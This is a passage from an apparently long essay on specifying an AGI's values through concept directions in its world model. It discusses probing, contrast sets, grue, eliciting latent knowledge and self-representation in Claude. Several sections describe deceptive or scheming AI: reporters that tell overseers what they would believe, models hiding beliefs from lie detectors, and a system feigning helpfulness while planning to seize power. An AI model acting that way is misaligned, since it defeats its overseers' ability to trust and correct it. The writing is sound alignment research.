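The first two statements differ by (1, 1) and the last two by (1, −1). The average difference is (1, 0), the same as for help and thanks.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Their difference-of-means probes were right 96% of the time on one Llama model and 99% on a larger one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording gets 50% on the same test, so the probes had detected more than a pattern of words. They were not simply detecting likely text either, because the larger model usually assigned lower probabilities to the true negated Spanish statements than to the false ones.

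The same approach failed when the training data didn't include reversed statements. Probes trained on "larger than" statements about numbers classified "smaller than" statements correctly only 7% of the time in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The 7% score means the probe had learned something systematic and applied it backwards.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that how well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new simple statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked nearly all false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, the same training data gave a direction that worked on both simple and negated statements.

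That direction still didn't cover every kind of truth. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model did contain the information, but in a different form. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction substantially, which fits Noël's results.

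Other studies also report mixed results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that medical truth probes mostly survive a change in register, such as the level of formality, but perform worse on negation and on text from a different source. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a full probe's advantage over a single direction grows when the model has learned fewer of the facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that models have both general directions for truth and narrower ones for particular domains. It recommends training on the most varied data possible, but warns that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

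Researchers must also choose between directions that detect a concept well and directions that change behaviour well. Logistic regression may tilt its weights to reduce interference from another feature, which improves classification but moves the weights away from the concept's own direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means had more effect on a model's answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also finds that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best for steering, and that steering works better with directions nearer the difference of means. Neither result settles which direction Byrnes should use, because his critic would have to detect help in an imagined plan and then influence what the system does.

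### Lies, instructions and hidden beliefs

Work on lie detectors offers the closest model for separating helping from obeying. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that existing probes tracked things that usually accompany honesty, so they wrote test cases in which those things accompany dishonesty instead. In one set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the false answer, 11, appears in square brackets. Another set makes false answers more likely than true ones, and a third gives the model a character who privately believes something false.

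All eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. This is good evidence that choosing the right contrasts can fix a known problem, but it doesn't show how the new probe would perform on a correlate that nobody had thought to include.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that, across 31 models prompted to lie, lie detectors generally worked better on the more capable ones. But detectors that read activations did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A contrast set made from stories about helping could have the same weakness if the system represents help differently when it makes its own plans.

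### Pairs for "helping humans"

A contrast set for helping needs to separate helping from obeying, pleasing and appearing helpful. The simplest way is to keep one of these rivals the same in both versions of a case and change only whether the person actually benefits. Helping one person at another's expense needs a different kind of pair, because the person being helped benefits in both versions.

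| Rival | Version to prefer | Its partner | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | A passenger late for a train tells her driver to take the bridge, which is open, and he does | The bridge is closed | The driver obeys |
| Pleasing | A tutor's comments delight a student, and the corrections are right | The corrections are wrong | The student is delighted |
| Appearing helpful | A mechanic replaces worn brake pads and says the car is safe | The mechanic only cleans the pads | The mechanic's assurance |
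| Helping at another's cost | A clinic gives a patient an earlier appointment that nobody else wanted | It takes the appointment from someone sicker | The patient gets treated sooner |

For each of the first three rivals, the programmers also need pairs in which neither version contains that rival. For example, the driver might ignore the passenger and take a tunnel that turns out to be open in one version and closed in the other. The programmers need some pairs to include a neutral case, such as a passenger with no train to catch, so that the direction doesn't merely separate help from failure or harm.

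Changing a single word makes it easy to see what differs between the two versions, but the direction can then include the meaning of that word as well as the concept. If "open" always appears in the helpful version, the average difference will include openness. Other pairs should therefore have "closed" in the helpful version, as when a neighbour makes sure that an old man's gas valve is closed. People should write some of the pairs, and every kind of contrast should appear in several wordings and settings.

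The programmers could hold out test cases where helping conflicts directly with a rival concept, such as obedience. For example, the driver could refuse to take the closed bridge and get the passenger to her train another way, or obey and make her miss it. The refusal should score higher along a direction for helping.

Unfamiliar cases are particularly important for distinguishing real help from the appearance of help. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a similar test for truth, in which a model sees statements that are obviously true or false and is then tested on surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models did not improve steadily on this test during training. The programmers could build their direction from obvious examples of help, then test it on a dentist pulling out an infected tooth and a charming adviser selling a useless investment.

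The clinic pair raises a different problem, which is that help cancels out. We can write each version as two numbers, one for help and one for harm to others. The preferred version is (1, 0) and its partner is (1, 1), so the difference is (0, −1), and the pair contributes only a penalty for harming someone else.

If the other three pairs each give (1, 0), the average of all four is (0.75, −0.25). Taking the appointment from the sicker patient then scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, still better than doing nothing. If half of all the pairs were like the clinic pair, the average would be (0.5, −0.5) and the same act would score 0. The number of pairs of each kind that the programmers wrote would therefore determine how much harm to one person is acceptable for the sake of another.

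## Why examples may fail to single out one concept

However carefully the programmers balance their pairs, they can only write so many, and a system acting in the world will meet situations that none of the pairs cover. Philosophers call this kind of problem underdetermination. For "helping humans", the argument goes as follows:

1. The programmers check a finite number of cases.
2. More than one pattern in the world model fits all of those cases.
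3. Some of the patterns that fit differ from the target in cases that matter.
4. Nothing in the search favours the target over its rivals.
5. Therefore, a pattern's success on the cases does not show that it is the target.

The programmers may have found the right pattern, but their results would look the same if they had found another pattern that fits the same examples.

Nobody disputes that the cases are finite. The toy network shows how much room they can leave. Its activation was (4, 4, 1) for the nurse and (0, 0, 3) for the empty car park. Take any direction of the form (0.5 + c, 0.5 − c, 0). The car park scores 0 on it, and the nurse scores

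4 × (0.5 + c) + 4 × (0.5 − c) = 4

whatever the value of c. Setting c to 0.5 gives the direction for help, and −0.5 gives the one for thanks. If c is −1, the direction is (−0.5, 1.5, 0), and the stranger who secretly pays off a debt scores −2. A system that valued this direction would avoid helping anyone in secret.

Real activations are much longer. If an activation has 5,000 numbers and the programmers fix the scores of 1,000 cases, they can still change the weights in at least 4,000 independent ways without altering any of those scores. Yes-or-no labels constrain the weights even less, because they fix only which side of a cutoff each score falls on.

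Most of these directions probably don't represent anything the system uses, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that the world model contains a rival pattern. A better reason to expect one is that predicting people requires a concept of what they call help, and what people call help usually does help.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this argument in the 1950s, in *The New Riddle of Induction*. If every emerald examined so far is green, that seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines the word "grue" using a chosen time t, such as midnight tonight. Things examined before t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue, so an emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

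Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue as well as the claim that all emeralds are green. But if all emeralds are grue, the first one examined tomorrow will be blue. Someone could invent any number of similar words, each with its own prediction.

The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but Goodman argues that this does not make the word artificial, because it depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.

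Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched: people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this fails to solve the problem. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that we can't know which words are entrenched any better than we can know the facts about nature that entrenchment was supposed to replace. Past uses of "green" are also finite in number and fit "grue" equally well.

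Even if entrenchment does exclude "grue", it wouldn't do much to distinguish being helped from being thanked, obeyed or pleased, because people have made predictions about all four for equally long.

Goodman also described a problem closer to the programmers' own. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed a way to recover colours from similarity alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with six bars: one black, one red, one green, one green and black, one black and red, and one with all three colours. Carnap's method uses only information about which bars share a colour, and groups bars together if each shares a colour with every other. This correctly gives one group for each of black, red and green.

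If we paint half of the green bar black, green never appears without black. The method still finds black and red, but it loses green because everything green now belongs to the larger black group. Goodman called this the difficulty of constant companionship. Adding one pure green bar would fix this, much as one secret gift can separate help from thanks in the toy network.

### Cows, horses at night and the eye

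Goodman's riddle is about which predictions the evidence supports, while the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor named in 1984, is about what a brain state means. Landau and Keren's puzzle about dogs and horses is one version. In another, the same brain state occurs when someone sees a cow and when they see a horse at night. We would like to say that it means "cow", but it could mean "cow, or horse at night". The problem arises for causal theories of meaning, according to which a state is about whatever causes it in the right way.

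The same theories face a problem of distance. A cow reflects light, the light forms an image at the back of the eye, nerve cells there become active, and eventually the brain state occurs. Every step in this chain helps cause the state, so it isn't clear why the state is about the cow and not the image or the activity in the eye. For a system that learns from video, the chain runs from an act of helping to the footage of it and then to the signal from the camera.

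The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews the main answers to the question of which of its causes a mental state represents. One answer is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light. This excludes a horse mistaken for a cow at night, but the image of a cow in the eye also causes the state under normal conditions, so the state might mean that image. It might also mean "cow in good light".

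Another answer appeals to evolution. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons have the function of detecting dogs. Fodor objected that the rabbits would survive just as well if the function were to detect anything that looks like a dog. Defenders replied that only real dogs eat rabbits. But if being eaten is what matters, the neurons may represent "predator" instead of "dog".

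Learning could supply the function instead, which is the most relevant option for an AI. A teacher shows the learner cows until the state reliably occurs in response to them, and any later response to a horse counts as an error. But if the learner had seen a horse at night on the last day of training, the state would have occurred then too. One could equally say that the learner had acquired the concept "cow, or horse at night". The teacher's intention to teach "cow" doesn't determine which concept the learner acquired. Byrnes's programmers face the same problem when they label scenes.

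Fodor's own proposal was that horses cause the state only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped, cows would still cause it. This explains the horse at night fairly well. It works less well for distance, because cows cause the state through many different sights and sounds, and there is no single one that all the others depend on. An electrode could also trigger the state whether or not cows ever did.

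No answer is generally accepted. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory must also solve both problems together, a task they call "the hard problem". They examine eight basic theories that rely only on probabilities, and 240 combinations of them.

Programmers could leave much of this to philosophers, because a correct theory of meaning would not change what the system does. If a pattern activates in response to undeserved thanks, a system that values the pattern will be drawn to undeserved thanks. This is true whether the pattern misrepresents help or correctly represents something else.

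### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a form of the problem that arises when people train an AI to answer questions. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond and is operated by an AI. For each plan the AI considers, a part of the AI called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera would show, and people judge whether the video looks good. The AI then chooses plans whose videos people would like.

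Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might lead to someone replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor has to take this into account to predict what the camera will show afterwards, so the information is somewhere inside it. The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

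Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's world model and states it in human terms. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
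| A clumsy robber takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only situations like the first two, so both reporters score perfectly. They differ in the third, which the designers built the reporter to detect.

Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and they don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. But they wanted a method that would work however the AI turned out to think, so they rejected any method if they could describe a believable way for it to fail. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method that meets this standard exists.

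### Help as an observer would judge it

The counterpart for helping is a pattern that represents what an observer would judge to be help. Suppose an engineer is hired to fit a filter to a village well. In one scene, the filter works, and everyone watching calls it help. In another, she takes the money and leaves, and nobody calls it help. In a third, the filter makes the water clear but leaves arsenic in it. The villagers are delighted, and the labellers, who cannot know about the arsenic, mark the scene as help.

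A world model has to represent the arsenic somehow to predict that the villagers will fall ill in ten years. A pattern for help would use that information, unlike a pattern for what observers call help. The programmers can't tell from the first two scenes which pattern they have found.

Byrnes's programmers are worse off than the SmartVault's designers in one respect. The SmartVault's reporter has to learn to simulate people during its training, but a world model that predicts people probably has a pattern for what they would call help, a rival to the concept of help itself, before the programmers begin their search.

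The third scene misleads the programmers if they label it wrongly. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes and make this kind of mistake in 10 of them. A perfect pattern for help then matches 99% of the labels, while the pattern for what observers call help matches all of them. If the programmers chose the pattern that matched more labels, they would choose the wrong one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both points. In its example, an AI judges whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible in training and beyond will give the answers the engineer would accept, not the ones it believes. The AI may also learn to do this if the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would misjudge some other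 code.

The second result depends on the fourth premise of the argument above, that training does not favor one AI over another when both perform equally well. The result shows only that training may go wrong, and it applies only to training that depends on what the AI does. Programmers who look inside the system could in principle do better, but if they look only at when a pattern is active, they are in much the same position as the engineer.

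### Whether the search favours simple concepts

One reply to the argument is that learning systems tend to find simple concepts, or natural ones in Wentworth's sense, and "grue" is neither. Goodman would ask in which language grue is less simple than green. A network's definite internal structure provides a reasonable answer. If the network stores green directly and would need to combine colour with a date to get grue, then green is simpler for that network, whatever words we use.

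This is a good reason not to worry about grue, but a weaker reason to rule out being thanked or looking helpful, which are also natural concepts and may be easier to represent than helping.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way of matching the predictor's concepts to ours, so the penalty ought to favour the translator. But the matching could be very complicated. If the predictor represented the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room would take a complicated calculation. In Byrnes's case the penalty might favour the human simulator from the start, because it can use a model of how people reason that already exists.

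They also considered rewarding reporters that reach an answer early in the predictor's reasoning. They imagine a robber who settles what people will believe, by rigging the camera to always show the diamond, before deciding whether to steal it. The well example has the same order, since the villagers' opinion of the filter is clear on the first day but its effect on their health takes years to appear.

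Experiments also suggest that a preference for natural concepts can select a concept the programmers didn't intend. Canavan and colleagues asked a language model to judge online comments for one property, such as toxicity, when the comments also varied in another. Most methods picked up whichever property was more prominent in the model, even when the prompt asked for the other, so they did well when asked about toxicity and badly when asked about something less prominent. Probes trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger didn't reliably solve the problem, and combining them with methods that use no labels helped only partly.

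*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a more extreme case. It defines the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but tells the model only to judge which is better. The paper's method, which looks for labels that are consistent according to the model, did no better than guessing. Helping is a far more natural concept than mentioning the sun, but several competing concepts are natural too.

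### Whether better cases can remove the rivals

A second reply is that the programmers only have to exclude the patterns in this world model that would do harm, not every pattern that could exist. Goodman could invent rivals without end, but a network is finite. If each well-chosen case excludes half of the remaining candidates, 20 cases can reduce a million candidates to about one. Contrast sets take this approach, and they do remove rivals such as thanks.

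The calculation assumes that the programmers can find such cases and label them correctly. This is difficult when the pattern they need to exclude represents what observers would judge. They need a case that observers would get wrong, but they are observers themselves and may get it wrong too.

Staging a scene could let people label it correctly even when an observer could not. Someone who fits a filter that she knows will leave the arsenic in can give the correct label, though nobody watching could. Christiano and colleagues discuss the same idea for the vault. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An operator exploits the ninth, and an observer who checks three others notices nothing. A reporter that copied the observer would then give wrong answers in training.

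But a reporter that imitated an observer who had checked all hundred would still get everything right. It would fail only if the AI later found a weakness that depended on a fact about transistors no human knows. Likewise, staged scenes could give the programmers a pattern for what a very well-informed person would judge to be help.

That would be much better than a pattern that tracks being thanked. A system that valued it would not poison a well with arsenic, though it might do so with a chemical whose effects nobody had discovered. How much this matters depends on how much more the system knows than we do.

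The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes another proposal, which uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the designers would reward reporters whose answers differ. For the concept of helping, the pair would be two wells with equally clear water and equally grateful villagers, where only one well leaves the villagers better off. Rewarding any difference is risky, though, because a pattern could separate the two wells by something else.

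### Whether a near miss is good enough

Byrnes hopes the pattern doesn't have to be exactly right. He is aiming for a future much better than today's world, not the best possible one, and several patterns close to "human flourishing" might lead there. Christiano and colleagues limit their goal in a similar way. They count a reporter as a failure only if it gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, and they set borderline cases aside.

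A concept that nearly matches the intended one on familiar scenes can differ from it greatly elsewhere, and a capable system would search for unfamiliar plans that score highly. Byrnes gives the example of a system that stops human society from ever changing, because people who had changed would fit its concept of human flourishing less well.

He has also suggested that the system reject plans when its assessments start to disagree in unusual ways. Programmers could build on this by keeping several of the patterns that pass their checks and scoring each plan by its lowest result. In the toy network, with one pattern for help and one for thanks, the nurse still scores 4. The man who accepts thanks for work he did not do scores 0, as the programmers want, but so does the stranger who secretly pays off a debt.

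A system like this would miss many chances to help, and one that kept too many patterns might never do anything. Byrnes thinks a hesitant early AGI could still be useful, but he expects programmers to reduce its caution until it starts getting things done. The method protects people only if at least one pattern responds to the harm. If every pattern represents some version of what observers would think, the filter will score well on all of them.

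### When there may be no right pattern

The argument assumes there is a definite concept to find. A diamond is either in the room or not, but the concept of helping is vaguer. When a father pays his grown-up son's rent for the tenth year, people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether he is helping. Two patterns could classify every clear case the same way but differ on the father, and there might be no fact about which one matches the human concept.

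There might also be no fact about what the patterns represent. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan writes that no available theory based on information or biological function gives mental states the precise content we assume they have. Quine held a similar view about the word "gavagai". Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the AI and its developers share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions are easier to accept for the diamond than for helping.

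If this is right, no fact settles whether the father's case counts as helping, so the programmers can't be wrong about it. They can still be wrong about the well, because leaving arsenic in drinking water clearly isn't helping. The system will have to treat the father's case in some way, so when the programmers choose one of the two patterns, they also decide what it will do for the son.

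## Telling "I am helping" apart from "someone is helping"

A nurse who changes a patient's bandage is clearly helping. But a pattern that responds correctly to the nurse could still be the wrong one to reward, because the designers may want the system to care about its own conduct, not other people's. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem.

Byrnes gives the example of a system that watches a labelled video of Alice deceiving Bob, and whose designers assign a negative valence to the concept it learns. He would congratulate them if they told him "my AGI dislikes being deceptive", but if they said "my AGI dislikes it when people are deceptive", he would tell them to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone.

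He doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A system that dislikes only its own deceptions can avoid them by telling the truth or saying nothing. But if it dislikes all deception, then as long as people can talk to each other, it could reduce deception further by watching them, controlling what they say or getting rid of them. It might even lie to them if one lie would prevent many others.

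### Two kinds of example

Programmers can find any number of videos in which people help one another, but a pattern found this way may represent help by anyone. To find "I am helping" directly, they would have to record the system while it was helping, and it would have to mean it. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that, without great interpretability tools, the only way to identify the activations for "I am being corrigible and helpful" is to catch the system being sincerely so. (A corrigible system is roughly one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

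A system's actions don't show whether it is sincere. A system that plans to seize power next year has good reason to be useful today, and the programmers would then label its scheming as help. Better tools for reading its motives would solve this, but programmers who had those tools would have little need for the recording.

This was one of Byrnes's reasons for using "human flourishing" as the target in his 2023 plan. Flourishing happens to people, so the system can learn about it from videos without having to recognise its own part in it. But that makes it an impersonal goal, the kind that alarmed him in the case of deception.

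### Byrnes's suggestions

Byrnes has two tentative ideas for turning third-person examples into a first-person preference. Interpretability tools might show how the world model represents the system itself, and programmers could then use that to manipulate the system's thoughts. Programmers could also learn from human social instincts, which already do something similar. For example, a person who notices that all their friends are wearing green lipstick may start wanting to wear it too. A commenter on his work speculated that our sense of being a first person evolved partly to let us learn from other people's experiences.

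If neither idea works, the fallback is to let the system act and label what it does. Byrnes calls this scary, because the actions might be dangerous and the labels can't distinguish lying from getting caught lying. He thinks a system that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, but he isn't confident.

Programmers could also ask the system whether it is being helpful, but a control experiment by Lederman and Mahowald suggests the answer would be unreliable. They injected a thought into a model while showing it a conversation with a different, fictional model, then asked whether the fictional model had an injected thought. At many layers, the real model answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, though it had no evidence about the fictional one. A model that says it is being helpful may likewise just tend to answer yes to questions of that form.

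### Whether it should matter who helps

Some people would say that the system should care about outcomes, whoever brings them about. Byrnes grants that there is a good argument for this among humans. He blames first-person thinking for much that he dislikes, such as jockeying for credit, avoiding blame and treating harm one allows as less serious than harm one does. When two robots see a man drowning, the slower one will let the faster one go first if it simply wants him saved, but it might get in the way if it wants to be the rescuer.

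Byrnes still wants early AGIs to have first-person preferences, for safety. He would like them to regard a bad event they caused as much worse than one they had nothing to do with. Such a system would presumably be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. He also thinks people's idea of responsibility is fairly robust. For example, someone who builds a bank-robbing robot can't escape blame by saying the robot did it.

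This argument is stronger for deception than for helping. A system can avoid deceiving people by doing nothing, but it has to act to help them. If it valued its own acts of help, it might break the lift in a block of flats so that it could carry everybody's shopping upstairs. A first-person goal of helping would therefore also need first-person prohibitions, such as one against causing the problems it solves.

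### Whose emotions Claude represents

Programmers can look for "I am helping" only if the system represents it differently from "someone is helping". The emotion study of Claude tested a similar distinction, using vectors computed from stories.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the emotion in a good reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended, and Claude replies with concern. The team measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message, at the marker just before Claude's reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The values just before the reply correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. So the activity just before the reply seems to reflect what Claude is about to express more than what the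 user has expressed, although eight messages is a small sample.

In a larger experiment, Claude wrote dialogues between a human and an AI, with an emotion chosen independently at random for each, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. For every emotion, the researchers computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking.

| | While the human speaks | While the AI speaks |
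|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| AI's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For a given emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. Claude therefore represents the two roles separately, and neither representation is specific to Claude. The results were much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no significant patterns specific to the human or the AI.

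"Present speaker" works like the word "I", which refers to whoever is talking. If Claude represents helping in the same way, programmers could find a pattern for "the present speaker is helping" that is active both when Claude helps a user and when a nurse speaks kindly in a novel. A system that valued this pattern might satisfy that value by writing dialogue for helpful characters. Using first-person stories wouldn't fix this, because the "I" in a story is also a character. The emotion study's stories already mixed first-person and third-person narration.

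The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other speaker. The researchers gave Claude the greeting "Hi, Claude" and strengthened one vector at a time. Claude offered reassurance when they strengthened the vector for the other speaker being afraid, and apologised when they strengthened the one for anger. The present-speaker vectors most similar to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". By analogy, a pattern for "the other speaker is helping" might include gratitude, a correlate that careful contrast sets are meant to remove.

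Emotions may not be typical of how a model represents its own character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites work that compared the directions for many characters in models trained as assistants and found that they differed mainly along an axis for the Assistant itself. A model could therefore have a distinct representation of the Assistant and still use the same emotion vectors for everyone.

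### The search for a lasting state

The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Programmers would like a pattern for "I am being helpful" to last longer. If a system spends an afternoon sorting out someone's accounts, it is being helpful the whole time, even while it is doing division. A pattern that stayed active throughout would also let programmers notice if the system's motive changed halfway.

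Sofroniew and colleagues were looking for a lasting state of this kind when they trained the classifier that did well on new dialogues but failed on ordinary documents. Their scenarios first describe what a character feels, then give the character's words in one of five situations. The classifier had to use the activations during the character's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. Its accuracy on held-out scenarios depended on the situation.

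| What the character does | Accuracy (guessing: 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story that expresses a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

On ordinary documents, the classifier's responses were very weak and in the wrong places. Without that test, the researchers might have concluded from the other results that they had found the lasting state. The classifier had even done slightly better when the character hid the emotion than when the character showed it.

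The classifier may instead have learned cues that the researchers introduced when they made the training data. The opening description states the emotion, so the classifier may have picked up a trace of that sentence in the later activations. In the four non-neutral situations, a model also wrote the character's words after being given the intended emotion, so the words themselves may contain clues. The neutral conversations already existed, and a model added only the description, which would explain why accuracy was so much lower on them.

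Programmers looking for "I am being helpful" might create similar data by describing one assistant as sincerely wanting to help and another as only wanting to impress its boss, then training a classifier on what the two assistants say. The classifier could do very well on held-out scenarios by detecting these descriptions of motive. Records of the system's real work don't include such descriptions, so the programmers would have to check the classifier on those records, where they don't know the right answers.

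In a related experiment, the team looked for representations of hidden emotions by averaging activations over dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. But the resulting vectors mostly responded to people denying or covering up an emotion. When the researchers strengthened the fear vector, a man whose life had been threatened said he wasn't afraid of anything. A similar search for insincere help might find a pattern for keeping up appearances. That pattern could serve as a warning sign, but its absence wouldn't show that the system was sincere.

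The team suggests that Claude could still have a lasting emotional state, either in a form that a weighted sum can't read or in stored information that the model retrieves when needed. A language model can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to keep a state continuously active. Brains rely more on ongoing activity to maintain a state, so a brain-like AGI might have a lasting pattern where Claude doesn't. But that pattern might vary from one occasion to the next. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent vectors in Claude.

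### A mark for "mine"

A system could also represent helping in one way for everybody and add a separate mark when the helper is itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found a mark of this sort for messages. They gave 25 open models the same text as the model's own earlier message, as a user's message or as a system instruction. Their account of the activations, leaving out noise, is:

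h ≈ c + u if the message is the model's own, and h ≈ c otherwise

Here c is the content and u is the mark. Thirteen of the models had such a mark. Seven of those could also identify their own messages, while no model without a mark could. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a 77% probability when the message was its own, but never more than 7% otherwise.

The researchers then edited eight directions at each layer in six of the models that could recognise their own messages, giving a model's own message the values of a user's message. All six stopped identifying their own messages as theirs. The reverse edit made them identify users' messages as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. The edits did not affect the models' answers to questions about a message's content. This is encouraging for Byrnes's first suggestion, because it shows that programmers can sometimes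 change who a model thinks wrote a message without changing how it interprets the message.

However, the mark follows the label in the conversation whether or not the model wrote the text, so a forged label would also produce it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a distinction that depends less on labels. Models trained as assistants predicted the next token more confidently when reading their own text than another model's, even without the usual chat format. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference. In one family of models, the difference first appeared after training on example replies that the model hadn't written, so the model didn't have to learn it from its own actions.

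This creates a timing problem for Byrnes's programmers. They may want the system to watch and predict for as long as possible before it acts, but a system that has only watched may not yet have a distinct pattern for its own conduct. Brains also use some of the same neurons for performing an action and for seeing another perform it, and *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) describes such neurons in macaques. Videos might be enough to find a shared pattern like this, but the programmers would still need the mark.

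They would also have to combine the two, which raises the same problem as building "helping humans" out of "helping" and "humans". Suppose the critic adds 1 for helping and 1 for the mark:

| Thought | Helping | Mine | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I help Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anna helps Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I tidy my files | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna tidies her files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

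With the sum, the system values tidying its own files as much as Anna's help. The product gives the intended result, but a critic that works by weighted averages can't multiply, so the programmers would have to change the critic or find a single pattern that already represents "I am helping".

### Learning from other people's conduct

Training a language model on examples of other people can change how the model itself behaves, and this doesn't require finding a first-person pattern inside it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about humans. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of its conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite.

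The model picked up more behavior from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, when someone told the characters not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The trained assistant was more likely to talk about bees. When the researchers told it to be unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. This is a little like Byrnes's green lipstick, which people want because their own friends wear it.

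Such training may also change how the model represents other people. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions expressing a belief, such as being incapable. They presented the same sentences either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam. They then gave the models a questionnaire about everyday situations, including kinds of response that the training hadn't covered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers expressing the trained belief rose by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies and by 16.5 when they were presented as Sam's thoughts.

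Training a model on Sam's thoughts changed its judgements of Sam slightly more than its judgements of itself, and training it on its own replies changed its judgements of itself slightly more. But judgements of a third person, Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed by a similar amount. A system trained on examples of honest people might therefore become more honest and also expect honesty from everyone, without acquiring a preference specifically about its own conduct.

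A brain-like AGI might not learn from stories in this way. Language models learn to play an assistant by drawing on the human characters they have read about, so it makes sense that new stories about similar characters affect them. But if beliefs and desires update separately, as Byrnes expects, a brain-like AGI without something like human social instincts could read about many helpful people and learn what they do without coming to want to help.

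## Testing a candidate pattern

Suppose the programmers have a candidate direction that scores high on their scenes of helping and low on most others. Before they give it a valence, they need to know what it measures. Psychologists have a similar problem with shyness, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who writes a shyness questionnaire has to show that the answers measure shyness and not low mood.

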